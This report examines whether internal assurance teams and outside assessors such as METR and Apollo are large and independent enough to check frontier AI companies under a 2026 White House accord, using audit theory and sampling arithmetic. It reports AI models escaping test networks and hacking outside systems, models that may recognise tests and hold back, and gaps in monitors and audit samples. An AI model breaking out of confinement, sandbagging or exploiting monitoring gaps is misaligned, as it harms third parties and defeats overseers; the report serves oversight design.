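# Whether internal governance and external audit match the size of frontier AI companies

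## Internal assurance, external audit and the meaning of proportionality

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement on how companies that build advanced AI should check their own safety work and let outsiders check it. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. All except Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, are best known in this field as frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord applies to the systems these companies already sell.

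The signing followed a run of incidents in which AI models got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. In response the signatories promised four layers of "controls and audits", whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In outline they are:

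- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, with special attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to hacking by the models themselves;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes whatever is wrong with them;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
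- an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that problems get fixed.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan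 notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. As of the first week of December, no signatory appears to have named its auditor.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. For now, a company that misses one of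 the dates breaks only a public promise, unless other laws impose the same duty.

### Who does the work, who checks it and who hears the result

A single control can illustrate the four layers. Suppose a company confines a new model to a practice network to test how good it is at hacking. Engineers build the confinement and the alarms that should go off if the model gets out. They own this control and are accountable if it fails.

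The internal team then checks whether the confinement holds. Its members might try to reach the internet from inside the practice network, read a sample of the logs, and find out what the engineers did after the last alarm. This work is called assurance, which means checking a claim or a control and giving others a reasoned opinion on whether it holds. The external auditor does much the same, with less knowledge of the systems but fewer working relationships to protect. The board committee does no testing. It is useful because it hears from each group directly, whereas a report that goes through the head of research first can be softened considerably.

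The "three lines" model is an older corporate governance scheme for dividing up this work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, issued the current version in 2020 (an earlier version used the name "three lines of defence"). The first line is the managers and staff who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who advise and challenge the first line but still answer to management. The third line is internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. The board oversees all three lines, and external auditors are independent of the company.

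Most of the accord fits this scheme. The engineers responsible for confinement and alarms are the first line, and the board committee and outside auditor have obvious counterparts. The internal team is harder to place. The committee is to receive reports from "internal" auditors, which suggests that the signatories had the third line in mind. But the team must also ensure that problems get fixed, and if it takes charge of the fixes, it will be checking its own work next time. In the December timetable, the team's job is to monitor model safety, which sounds more like the second line.

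The difference matters because the four layers do not specify who appoints the head of this team, who sets its budget or who can dismiss its members. A company could meet the 31 December deadline with a compliance group that answers to the head of research, or with an internal audit department that answers to the directors. The same twenty people would probably find the same problems in either group, but they would be less free to report them if they answered to the head of research.

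### Three jobs that go by the name of audit

Outside checks have a similar ambiguity, since people use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs at an AI company.

An audit of accounts checks whether a company's financial statements give a fair picture of its finances, judged against accounting rules that the company did not write. In the United States, these are the generally accepted accounting principles, which a separate standard-setting board maintains. The financial auditor, an outside accounting firm, tests a sample of transactions, concentrates on errors large enough to change an investor's decision, and gives an opinion with reasonable rather than absolute confidence. A clean opinion gives investors good reason to trust the revenue figures, but the audit does not assess whether the company's models are safe.

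An audit of compliance with a company's own safety rules establishes whether the company did what it said it would do. Several frontier AI companies publish such rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set out tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can check whether staff ran the promised test before release, whether the right person approved the result, and whether the safeguard was switched on. The auditor can usually answer these questions, often from documents. But each company writes its own rules and can change them, so a company with lax rules may pass easily while a more careful competitor with strict rules fails.

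An assessment of how dangerous a model is measures it against a level of harm, whatever the company's rules are. The assessor might test whether the model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network, or work around the people supervising it. Accountants have agreed measures of profit, but there are none for these abilities, so the assessor usually has to build the tests and then argue about where to draw the line. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. If a model breaks into the network, the assessor has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the assessor may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

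Three assessors can therefore treat the same incident differently. Suppose a model escapes from its practice network, the company follows its written procedure for escapes exactly, and the financial cost is trivial. The financial auditor has no reason to mention it. The compliance auditor may record that the procedure worked. Someone assessing danger would want to know what the model did after it escaped and what a more capable successor might do.

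The signatories' promise is closest to a compliance audit. The outsider is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" or, in The Straits Times' paraphrase, whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Under either wording, the company decides what was intended. But the accord also allows for an "evaluator", which in AI usually means someone who tests models, and the December phrase about monitoring model safety also suggests testing. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its word by hiring either an accounting firm to inspect its paperwork or a group of researchers to attack its models.

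The order of the deadlines makes it even less clear what auditors should measure companies against. The auditors are due by the end of December and the minimum standards for controls a month later, so an auditor who starts on time may have no settled standards to use. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, Mascellino reports. Those meetings could eventually produce something like accounting rules for AI safety, but the companies being audited would write them.

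### What makes a check proportionate

Proportionality is the match between a checker's capacity and independence, on the one hand, and the size, complexity and possible harm of what it checks, on the other. Capacity means the staff, skills, time, computing power and access that the checker has for the work. A good part of it is countable:

- Staff, counting the people assigned to the job. A global accounting firm may employ hundreds of thousands and send six.
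- Hours. Five people working for three 40-hour weeks put in 600 hours, and if the company gives them the model three weeks before release, they cannot put in more without more people.
- Fees, which pay for the hours.
- Computing power, which limits how many times an assessor can run a model and how long each attempt can last.
- Access, which ranges from using the model as a customer would, through using it with its safeguards removed, to reading internal logs and interviewing staff. It is countable only roughly, as a list of what the checker can and cannot see.

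Fees need careful interpretation because a larger fee buys more work but also gives the auditor more reason to keep the client. The usual measure of this second effect is client importance, the share of an auditor's income, or of one office's income, that comes from a single client. A fee of two million dollars would be a negligible share of a global accounting firm's income, but it could be half the income of a small non-profit assessor.

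None of these quantities appears in the accord's four layers or in the December timetable. A company would meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, whether that auditor sends two people or two hundred.

Two people are not necessarily too few to audit a company with thousands of employees, because the sample needed to test a procedure can stay about the same size as the company grows. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether staff complete a safety checklist every time they give a model access to a new system, and suppose that they skip it 1% of the time. A random sample of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the company has ten thousand such cases or ten million. At 20 minutes a case, the work takes 100 hours, which one person can do in two and a half weeks.

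Complexity and possible harm do increase the number of cases an assessor must check. A company with twenty different controls needs about twenty samples, so the 100 hours become 2,000. If missing a failure would have serious consequences, a 95% chance of catching it may not be enough, and a 99% chance takes about 460 cases instead of 300. Most importantly, serious failures may be rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs of a model, an assessor needs about 300,000 runs. The constraint is then likely to be computing power, which extra staff would not provide.

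The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor draws cases at random from a complete list and recognises any failure among them, and if nobody is hiding failures. If the company has edited the list beforehand, even a large sample is much weaker evidence. But a small outside team can do more than its size suggests if a good internal audit department has already tested the controls, because the team can repeat some of that work and, if it proves reliable, rely on the rest.

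The size of a checking team means little until someone states what the team is supposed to conclude. Two people with the right documents can confirm in a week that a company ran a particular test before a particular release. To conclude responsibly that none of the company's AI agents had entered an outside system in the past six months, they would need full logs, a way to search them and a good deal of help.

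A headcount does not measure other conditions, such as expertise and independence. Fifty accountants who have never tried to draw out a model's hidden abilities may find less than three people who do it for a living. Expertise and capacity largely decide whether a checker can find a problem, but the checker also needs independence to be free to report it. Independence means having no financial, social or practical ties that would make the checker reluctant to report. The signatories called both the outside auditor and the board committee "independent", but the four layers contain no test of independence, such as a limit on how important one client can be to the auditor or a ban on selling the same company other services. Practical ties can also be contractual, such as a redaction right that lets a company remove certain information from an assessor's report before publication.

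A reported problem may go unaddressed if nobody with the power to act takes it up. That power might be a right to go straight to the board, to publish, or to delay a release. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, a larger checking team would not have helped unless it could also make the executives listen.

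## Staff and money at AI companies and at the bodies that check them

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its size because it set out to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company to disclose its finances first. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on 26 October. The company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is an average increase of nearly seven people a day.

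Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, from nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion as a slowdown.

Most of Anthropic's spending goes on computing and infrastructure, which cost nearly three times as much as staff in the first half of 2026. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, mentions $637 billion of commitments to pay for future computing, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. A headcount therefore understates how much there is to check, because computers do much of the company's work.

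Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?* recounts that in November 2025 OpenAI would not tell the Financial Times who its financial auditor was, although a person close to the company said it was one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Microsoft alone then held around $375 billion of unfulfilled contracts with OpenAI. Without the auditor's name, an outsider could not judge whether the fee was large enough to matter to the firm or whether the firm sold OpenAI anything else.

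Company-wide totals for Google, Meta and SpaceX make a poor comparison with Anthropic's, because they also cover search advertising, social networks and rockets.

### The assessors and who pays them

The best-known outside assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Anthropic's workforce has been growing by that many people about every five days. METR works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, four of the accord's six signatories, and also does its own research.

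The gap in money is wider than the gap in staff. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000. If all 35 of its staff earned that, its wage bill would be $17.6 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on its staff each day in the first half of 2026.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. If so, client importance in the strict sense is zero, so no AI company can threaten METR's income by taking its business elsewhere. Other assessors are more commercial. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, also promotes its own product, Watcher, and any sales of it to AI companies would count towards client importance.

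On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit AI lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor whose client might one day buy it has a financial tie that does not appear in its fee income. Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

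The Big Four have large staffs and money for new methods. KPMG has 276,000 employees and PwC has 364,000, according to *Wave Theory Notes* (2026), which makes PwC about 10,000 times the size of METR. EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) describes a multi-year, $1 billion investment by the firm's American arm in audit technology and talent. But most Big Four employees have never tested a frontier model, and the firms have commercial ties of their own to AI companies.

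In May 2026 PwC (2026) announced that it would expand its alliance with Anthropic, train and certify 30,000 of its staff on Claude, and set up a joint centre to build the technology into client work. Rework (2026) lists Deloitte and KPMG as Anthropic customers too. Client importance does not measure this kind of tie, because much of the money flows from the accounting firm to the AI company. PwC would presumably find it awkward to report serious faults in the controls around a product it was recommending to its clients.

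The gap in scale is easiest to see with the two sides next to each other.

| Organisation | Measure | Figure | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Revenue | $16.8 billion | July–September 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure costs | $8.945 billion | January–June 2026 | EconoTimes |
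| Anthropic | Staff costs | $3.152 billion | January–June 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Cash and similar securities | over $134 billion | October 2026 filing | Fried |
| OpenAI | Unfulfilled contracts with Microsoft | around $375 billion | November 2025 | Slashdot |
| METR | Employees | 35 | August 2026 | 金融界 |
| METR | Highest advertised salary | $503,000 | August 2026 | 金融界 |
| Apollo Research | Team inside OpenAI | 6 people for four months | agreed November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
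| KPMG | Employees | 276,000 | May 2026 | *Wave Theory Notes* |
| PwC | Employees | 364,000 | May 2026 | *Wave Theory Notes* |

### Six people among 5,300

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is one METR employee for about every 880 Anthropic employees, or 0.11%, and about a sixth of METR's staff. Sending six people to each of the accord's six signatories would take 36, one more than METR employed in August.

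Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people, but for only four months, which makes two person-years of work. If OpenAI had the same headcount as Anthropic, there would be one Apollo team member for every 880 employees during those four months, or one for every 2,650 averaged over a year. These figures leave out OpenAI's three other outside assessors.

A company's total headcount is probably the wrong number to compare with the number of outside assessors, since it includes salespeople, recruiters and lawyers who never work on a model. It would be more sensible to compare the assessors with the staff whose work they check. That ratio looks much better, but it can improve even as the assessors' job gets harder. Suppose a company has 300 safety staff and six outside assessors, or one assessor for every 50 staff. If it dismissed half its safety staff, the ratio would improve to one for every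 25, but the assessors would have less internal testing to rely on.

Neither ratio accounts for computing power, which can matter a lot, as METR's largest public investigation shows. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a small METR team investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments.

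If the average transcript were a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models that did most of the reading. This let a handful of people get through evidence that would otherwise have required a much larger staff.

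The method had two weaknesses. The team still worried about how far it could trust its AI's account of what the other AI had done, and checking that account by hand would have brought back the original problem. The team also needed OpenAI's permission to work quickly, and repeatedly asked the company to raise the limit on how much text it could process, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. An assessor in that position can process only as much as the company under investigation allows. The cost was trivial by the industry's standards, since Anthropic spends $400,000 on computing about every twelve minutes.

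Extra staff also make little difference if they arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It attributes some of the most severe risks to models that a company uses internally long before release, and others to the procedures around a model, such as monitoring that does not cover every use. Sixty people testing the final version would be about as likely to miss such problems as six. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded assessor (one whose staff work inside the company), but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

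Assessors may also need help from staff more than they need more documents. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. That is an exaggeration, as METR's work on the transcripts suggests, but six people who can ask an engineer why an alarm was off may well learn more in an afternoon than a larger team would from the logs.

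In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that METR has nothing like a regulator's power. If Gyges is right, a METR of 350 people would find more problems but have no more authority to insist that anyone deal with them.

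### Why assessors cannot simply hire more people

METR would like to be many times larger. Barnes told Business Insider that it can raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of people, according to 金融界. She said it has more work than its staff can cover. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked it for help.

Barnes has some reason to stress the shortage because her organisation is trying to recruit, but people elsewhere in the field describe it too. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) that the "AI universe is a very small one". He thinks very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about how these companies govern themselves. Irwin adds that training more of them may take longer than many advocates of outside auditing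 realise.

Pay is a large part of the difficulty, though METR's salaries are high by most standards. Anthropic's staff costs in the first half of 2026 work out at about $1.2 million a year per employee. That figure uses the September headcount, which was presumably higher than the average for those months, so the true figure is probably higher. The increase in share-based pay alone accounted for 60% of the total. METR is a non-profit and has no shares to offer, so someone choosing between the two may be comparing a good salary with a good salary plus a stake in one of the world's fastest-growing companies.

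Demand for outside auditors is also about to rise sharply. All six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire one by 31 December. A Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If each evaluation took six people four months, as Apollo's work at OpenAI will, evaluating a single company would occupy six people all year, not counting the compliance audit.

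The shortage also makes independence harder. Most people who know how to examine frontier models have worked at the companies that build them or have friends who work there. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

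Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to stop working on Anthropic altogether. That may be true, but applying those rules today would exclude many of the few people who can evaluate frontier models. AI companies and safety officials made a similar argument to Curi, saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to the work. They are probably right about the skills, so a government or company that wants both stricter independence and enough competent assessors will have to wait while new people train.

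### Whether an audit team needs a match for every developer

Chiodo sets a stricter standard for a competent team. He argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that lacks one.

Training a frontier model takes people who choose the data, design the rewards that shape the model's behaviour, run the computing clusters, build the monitoring and test for dangerous abilities. Each of them makes technical choices that could create a problem or hide one. For example, a reward might accidentally teach a model to conceal its mistakes. A security specialist reading the code may miss the flaw, while someone who has designed rewards might spot it in an hour. An audit team with no one who has designed rewards could therefore miss it, however many security specialists the team has.

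On this argument, the size of an audit team should depend on how many different kinds of work a company does. Anthropic's growth from 940 people to 5,300 would not by itself require a proportional increase in auditors, since many of the new employees do jobs that already existed. But there is a minimum team size, and six people are too few unless most of them can do several jobs. Apollo's six-person team has to examine four separate claims about OpenAI's models, on training, testing, internal use and monitoring, which leaves an average of one and a half people for each.

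Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Someone confirming that staff completed a safety checklist does not need to have designed a reward. Financial auditors do not reproduce every job at the companies they audit either, but bring in specialists where needed. PwC's *Audit Quality Report* (2025) records that specialists supplied 16.8% of the firm's audit hours in its 2025 financial year. An AI assessor could similarly borrow an expert on computing clusters for two weeks.

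Several assessors can also divide the roles. OpenAI's arrangement works somewhat like this, with Goodfire looking at the internal workings of models, Apollo at covert behaviour, and METR at failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The risk is that no team examines a particular problem, or that nobody is responsible for combining their findings.

Chiodo's argument is much stronger for claims about how a company trained a model. Among other claims, Apollo will examine whether "training did not incentivize subversion", and it is hard to see how anyone could test that without knowing how training rewards go wrong. So a team can have enough people for a compliance audit and still lack someone with the knowledge to assess danger.

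### Where more assessors could come from

Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask". But she told Irwin she does not think the challenge will be insurmountable, as long as people make a concerted effort.

The numbers partly support her optimism. If each of the six signatories needed 50 outside assessors, they would need 300 in total, and Anthropic alone has been adding that many employees about every six weeks. Many of those recruits work in sales or finance, so the comparison makes finding assessors look easier than it is. It still suggests a shortage of a few hundred specialists, whereas inspectors and safety engineers in the nuclear or aviation industries would number in the thousands.

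Money need not be an obstacle. A thousandth of Anthropic's cash would pay all 35 of METR's staff at its top advertised rate for more than seven years. METR would lose its financial independence if it took the money directly from Anthropic, so the money would have to pass through another body, such as a government or a fund that the companies pay into but do not control.

The companies' own employees are the most obvious source of skilled assessors. More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI may be advancing faster than humans can control it, according to 金融界. That is 37 times METR's staff. If one signatory in ten became an assessor, METR could grow nearly fivefold, although they would have to give up shares, which is harder than signing a letter. The recruits would also still have friends at the company they had left, and perhaps a financial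 interest in it, so they would need to wait before assessing its work.

Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies in the United States and China review each other's models. In one respect this is the best answer to Chiodo, because only another frontier company already employs someone in every role. But it would also let each reviewer see a competitor's secrets closely and give it a motive to find fault. Curi notes that some see the arrangement as unlikely because the companies compete.

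Governments could do some of the checks while private assessors expand. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill under which officials would do this during a transition. But Irwin explains that many American supporters of private auditing prefer it because they doubt that the government could staff such a programme or work fast enough. The bill would require the government to do both when qualified people are scarcest.

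Dividing the work would probably be the quickest way to ease the shortage of specialists. Accounting firms and contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, have people who could learn to check logs, approvals and records against a company's written rules, though their commercial ties would still need scrutiny. The few specialists who can test a model for dangerous abilities, or check its training data for signs of trouble, would then have more time for the work only they can do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that repeatable tests matter as well as expertise and access, according to EconoTimes. Other people can run a repeatable test, so its inventor does not have to run it every time.

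None of these sources would supply many people by the 31 December deadline, and the companies will keep growing while assessors recruit. An assessor would have had to multiply its staff by 5.6 in 21 months just to stay the same size relative to Anthropic.

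## Theory and experiments on whether auditors find and report problems

Hiring more assessors makes it more likely that one of them finds a fault, but not necessarily that anyone outside the team hears about it. Accounting researchers have long treated finding a problem and reporting it as separate probabilities. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it.

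That probability is the chance that the auditor finds the breach multiplied by the chance that it reports a breach it has found. If an auditor finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those, its quality is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If extra staff raise the share it finds to 99%, quality rises only to 0.495. If the original staff instead report 90% of what they find, quality rises to 0.81. If either chance is zero, quality is zero, however high the other is.

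DeAngelo defined quality as the market's estimate of this probability, because outsiders cannot watch an audit. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, point out that an auditor's assurance that it followed the standards means little to people who did not see the work, so they rely on the auditor's reputation. AI assessors are in much the same position, because few people outside the companies could judge whether METR or Apollo had tested a model well.

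DeAngelo's definition is a bit crude, since it treats a breach as either present or absent and ignores false alarms. In *Measuring audit quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng present it alongside the other widely cited definition, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, under which a better audit gives "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". That definition allows for degrees, which would suit an assessor who thinks a safeguard is barely adequate. DeAngelo's is still more useful here because it separates capacity from independence.

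### What an auditor loses by reporting

DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones. As Simunic and Stein explain her argument, she assumed that learning about a new client is expensive. Audit firms compete for the client by charging less than cost in the first year and make up the loss from later fees. The client can then pressure its auditor by threatening to leave early, which would deprive the auditor of those later profits. But if the auditor hides a fault to keep that client and is found out, it may lose its other clients too. The profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond" for its honesty, and an auditor with more clients has a larger bond.

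Client importance is 1% for an auditor with 100 equal clients and 50% for an auditor with two. In a simple model, a client always leaves if the auditor reports its faults, and an auditor caught hiding a fault loses every client. An auditor that reports a fault then loses one client. An auditor that hides it loses d × n clients on average, where n is the number of clients and d is the chance of getting caught. Reporting therefore loses fewer clients on average if d is greater than 1/n. A 2% chance of getting caught is enough to keep the larger auditor honest, but the smaller one needs a chance above 50%.

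These are strong assumptions. If only a tenth of clients leave after a scandal, a chance of getting caught below 10% would not deter the larger auditor, and even certain detection would not deter the smaller one. Simunic and Stein call the loss of all other clients an extreme assumption, and note that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client. They also doubt that lost profits are the main deterrent. An auditor who knowingly hides a material error commits fraud, and the threat of prison or a lost licence probably outweighs any fee. In their view, auditors differ mainly in how well they find errors and judge ambiguous cases.

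A large audit firm's local offices can also depend on single clients, as small auditors do. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) used clients' sales as a rough measure of their importance. The largest client of each of the five biggest American accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the sales that the whole firm audited, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales that its local office audited. A partner in a local office could therefore lose a lot by offending one client. However, a large client also brings more lawsuits and worse publicity if the audit goes wrong, which is a reason to be stricter with it. Only the records of real audit firms can show which incentive is usually stronger.

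METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. If so, it has no fees to lose, but it may still depend on the companies for access. It works with four of them, so if one ended its access, METR would lose about a quarter of what it can study. Under the same harsh assumptions, but with access in place of fees, METR is better off reporting a problem only if the chance of getting caught hiding it is above 25%. By this measure, METR has much more to lose from offending one company than an accounting firm with 100 clients does.

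The comparison may even be too favorable to METR, because it is not clear that other AI companies would drop an assessor for having been too lenient with a competitor. Companies want a strict financial auditor because investors pay more for shares when they trust the accounts. In an example from Simunic and Stein, an owner is selling half of a business that is worth $100,000 if its accounts are right and $80,000 if they are wrong. A buyer who cannot tell which is true will offer only $40,000, because an honest owner would reject anything much below $50,000 and a dishonest one would accept it. A credible audit that costs $3,000 raises the offer to $47,500, so the honest owner gains by paying for an auditor with a reputation for strictness.

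An AI company has the same motive only if somebody it depends on, such as a large customer, an insurer or a government, would treat it worse without a credible assessment. Otherwise, a lenient assessor is more convenient. The people most likely to punish METR for leniency are probably its donors and its staff, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. That is a real deterrent, but only if they learn of the leniency.

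Access also connects the two halves of DeAngelo's formula, finding problems and reporting them. A company annoyed by a report can hinder the assessor without expelling it, by answering questions slowly or refusing to raise a limit on computing, like the limit that METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise during the Hugging Face investigation. An assessor that reports bluntly this year may therefore find less next year, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

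### Why growth matters for some questions and not for others

The chance of finding a problem depends partly on how many cases the assessor examines. Call each separate use of a model a run, and suppose that a failure occurs at random in a fraction p of runs. A single random run has a 1 − p chance of showing no failure, so n random runs have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of showing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the assessor needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so:

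n ≈ 3/p

If the failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, the assessor needs about 30,000 runs. The required number does not depend on the company's total number of runs, so the sample of 300 checklist cases could stay the same size as the company grew.

Now suppose the assessor wants to rule out more than k failures among all N runs in a month. More than k failures in N runs means a failure rate above k/N. Putting k/N in place of p gives:

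n ≈ 3N/k

This sample grows in proportion to N. The table applies both formulas to the same failure as a company grows.

| Runs in a month | Sample to detect a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Failures at that rate | Sample to rule out more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 million |
| 10 billion | 30,000 | 1 million | 300 million |

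At a million runs the two samples are the same size, because 100 failures in a million is a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the last row, an assessor who checks 30,000 runs and finds no failures can still conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the company could have had nearly a million failures that month.

A company's size matters if the assessor cares about the number of failures rather than the failure rate. A rate is usually enough to judge a routine procedure, such as completing a checklist. But if each failure is a break-in at another organisation, the harm depends on the number of break-ins. A company whose models are used 100 times as much then needs 100 times as much checking to support the same promise about that number.

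The approximation fails when k is very small. To be 95% confident that no failure occurred, an assessor would have to examine 95% of all runs, because a sample of that size still has a 5% chance of missing a single bad run. For harms so severe that one case is too many, an assessor therefore needs continuous monitoring of nearly everything, or some other argument that the failure cannot happen.

The larger samples also contain too many transcripts for people to read. At five minutes a transcript, 30,000 transcripts would take one person a little over a year of full-time work, while 300 million would take 10,000 people the same time. An automatic monitor can narrow the search. If it flags 1% of the 10 billion runs and that 1% contains every failure, a sample of 3 million flagged runs is enough. But the assessor then has to find out how many failures the monitor misses, and those are among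 the other 9.9 billion runs. Planting known failures to see whether the monitor flags them would help if the real ones look similar.

How far to trust a clean result also depends on how likely a fault was beforehand. Simunic and Stein treat an audit as a statistical test and use Bayes' rule to combine its result with prior beliefs. Suppose a test has a 95% chance of finding a fault if there is one. If people first thought a fault was 20% likely, a clean result lowers that to about 1.2%. If they thought it was 80% likely, a clean result lowers that only to about 17%, and lowering it to 1.2% would take a sample nearly twice as large (about 5.8/p instead of 3/p).

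Their model also implies that people should want more powerful tests when an undetected error would do them more harm. This gives proportionality a theoretical basis. A company deserves more checking if a fault is more likely or more harmful, and neither the likelihood nor the harm depends simply on how many people the company employs.

The 95% level is a convention. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, refer to a similar 5% threshold for risk in financial audits. A 5% chance of missing a misstatement may be tolerable when some investors could lose money, but it looks high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A 99.9% chance of finding a failure that occurs with probability p per run takes about 6.9/p runs, or 69,000 if the failure occurs in 1 of 10,000. That is only about 2.3 times as many runs as a 95% chance takes, whereas a failure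 one-tenth as common takes ten times as many runs to find with the same certainty.

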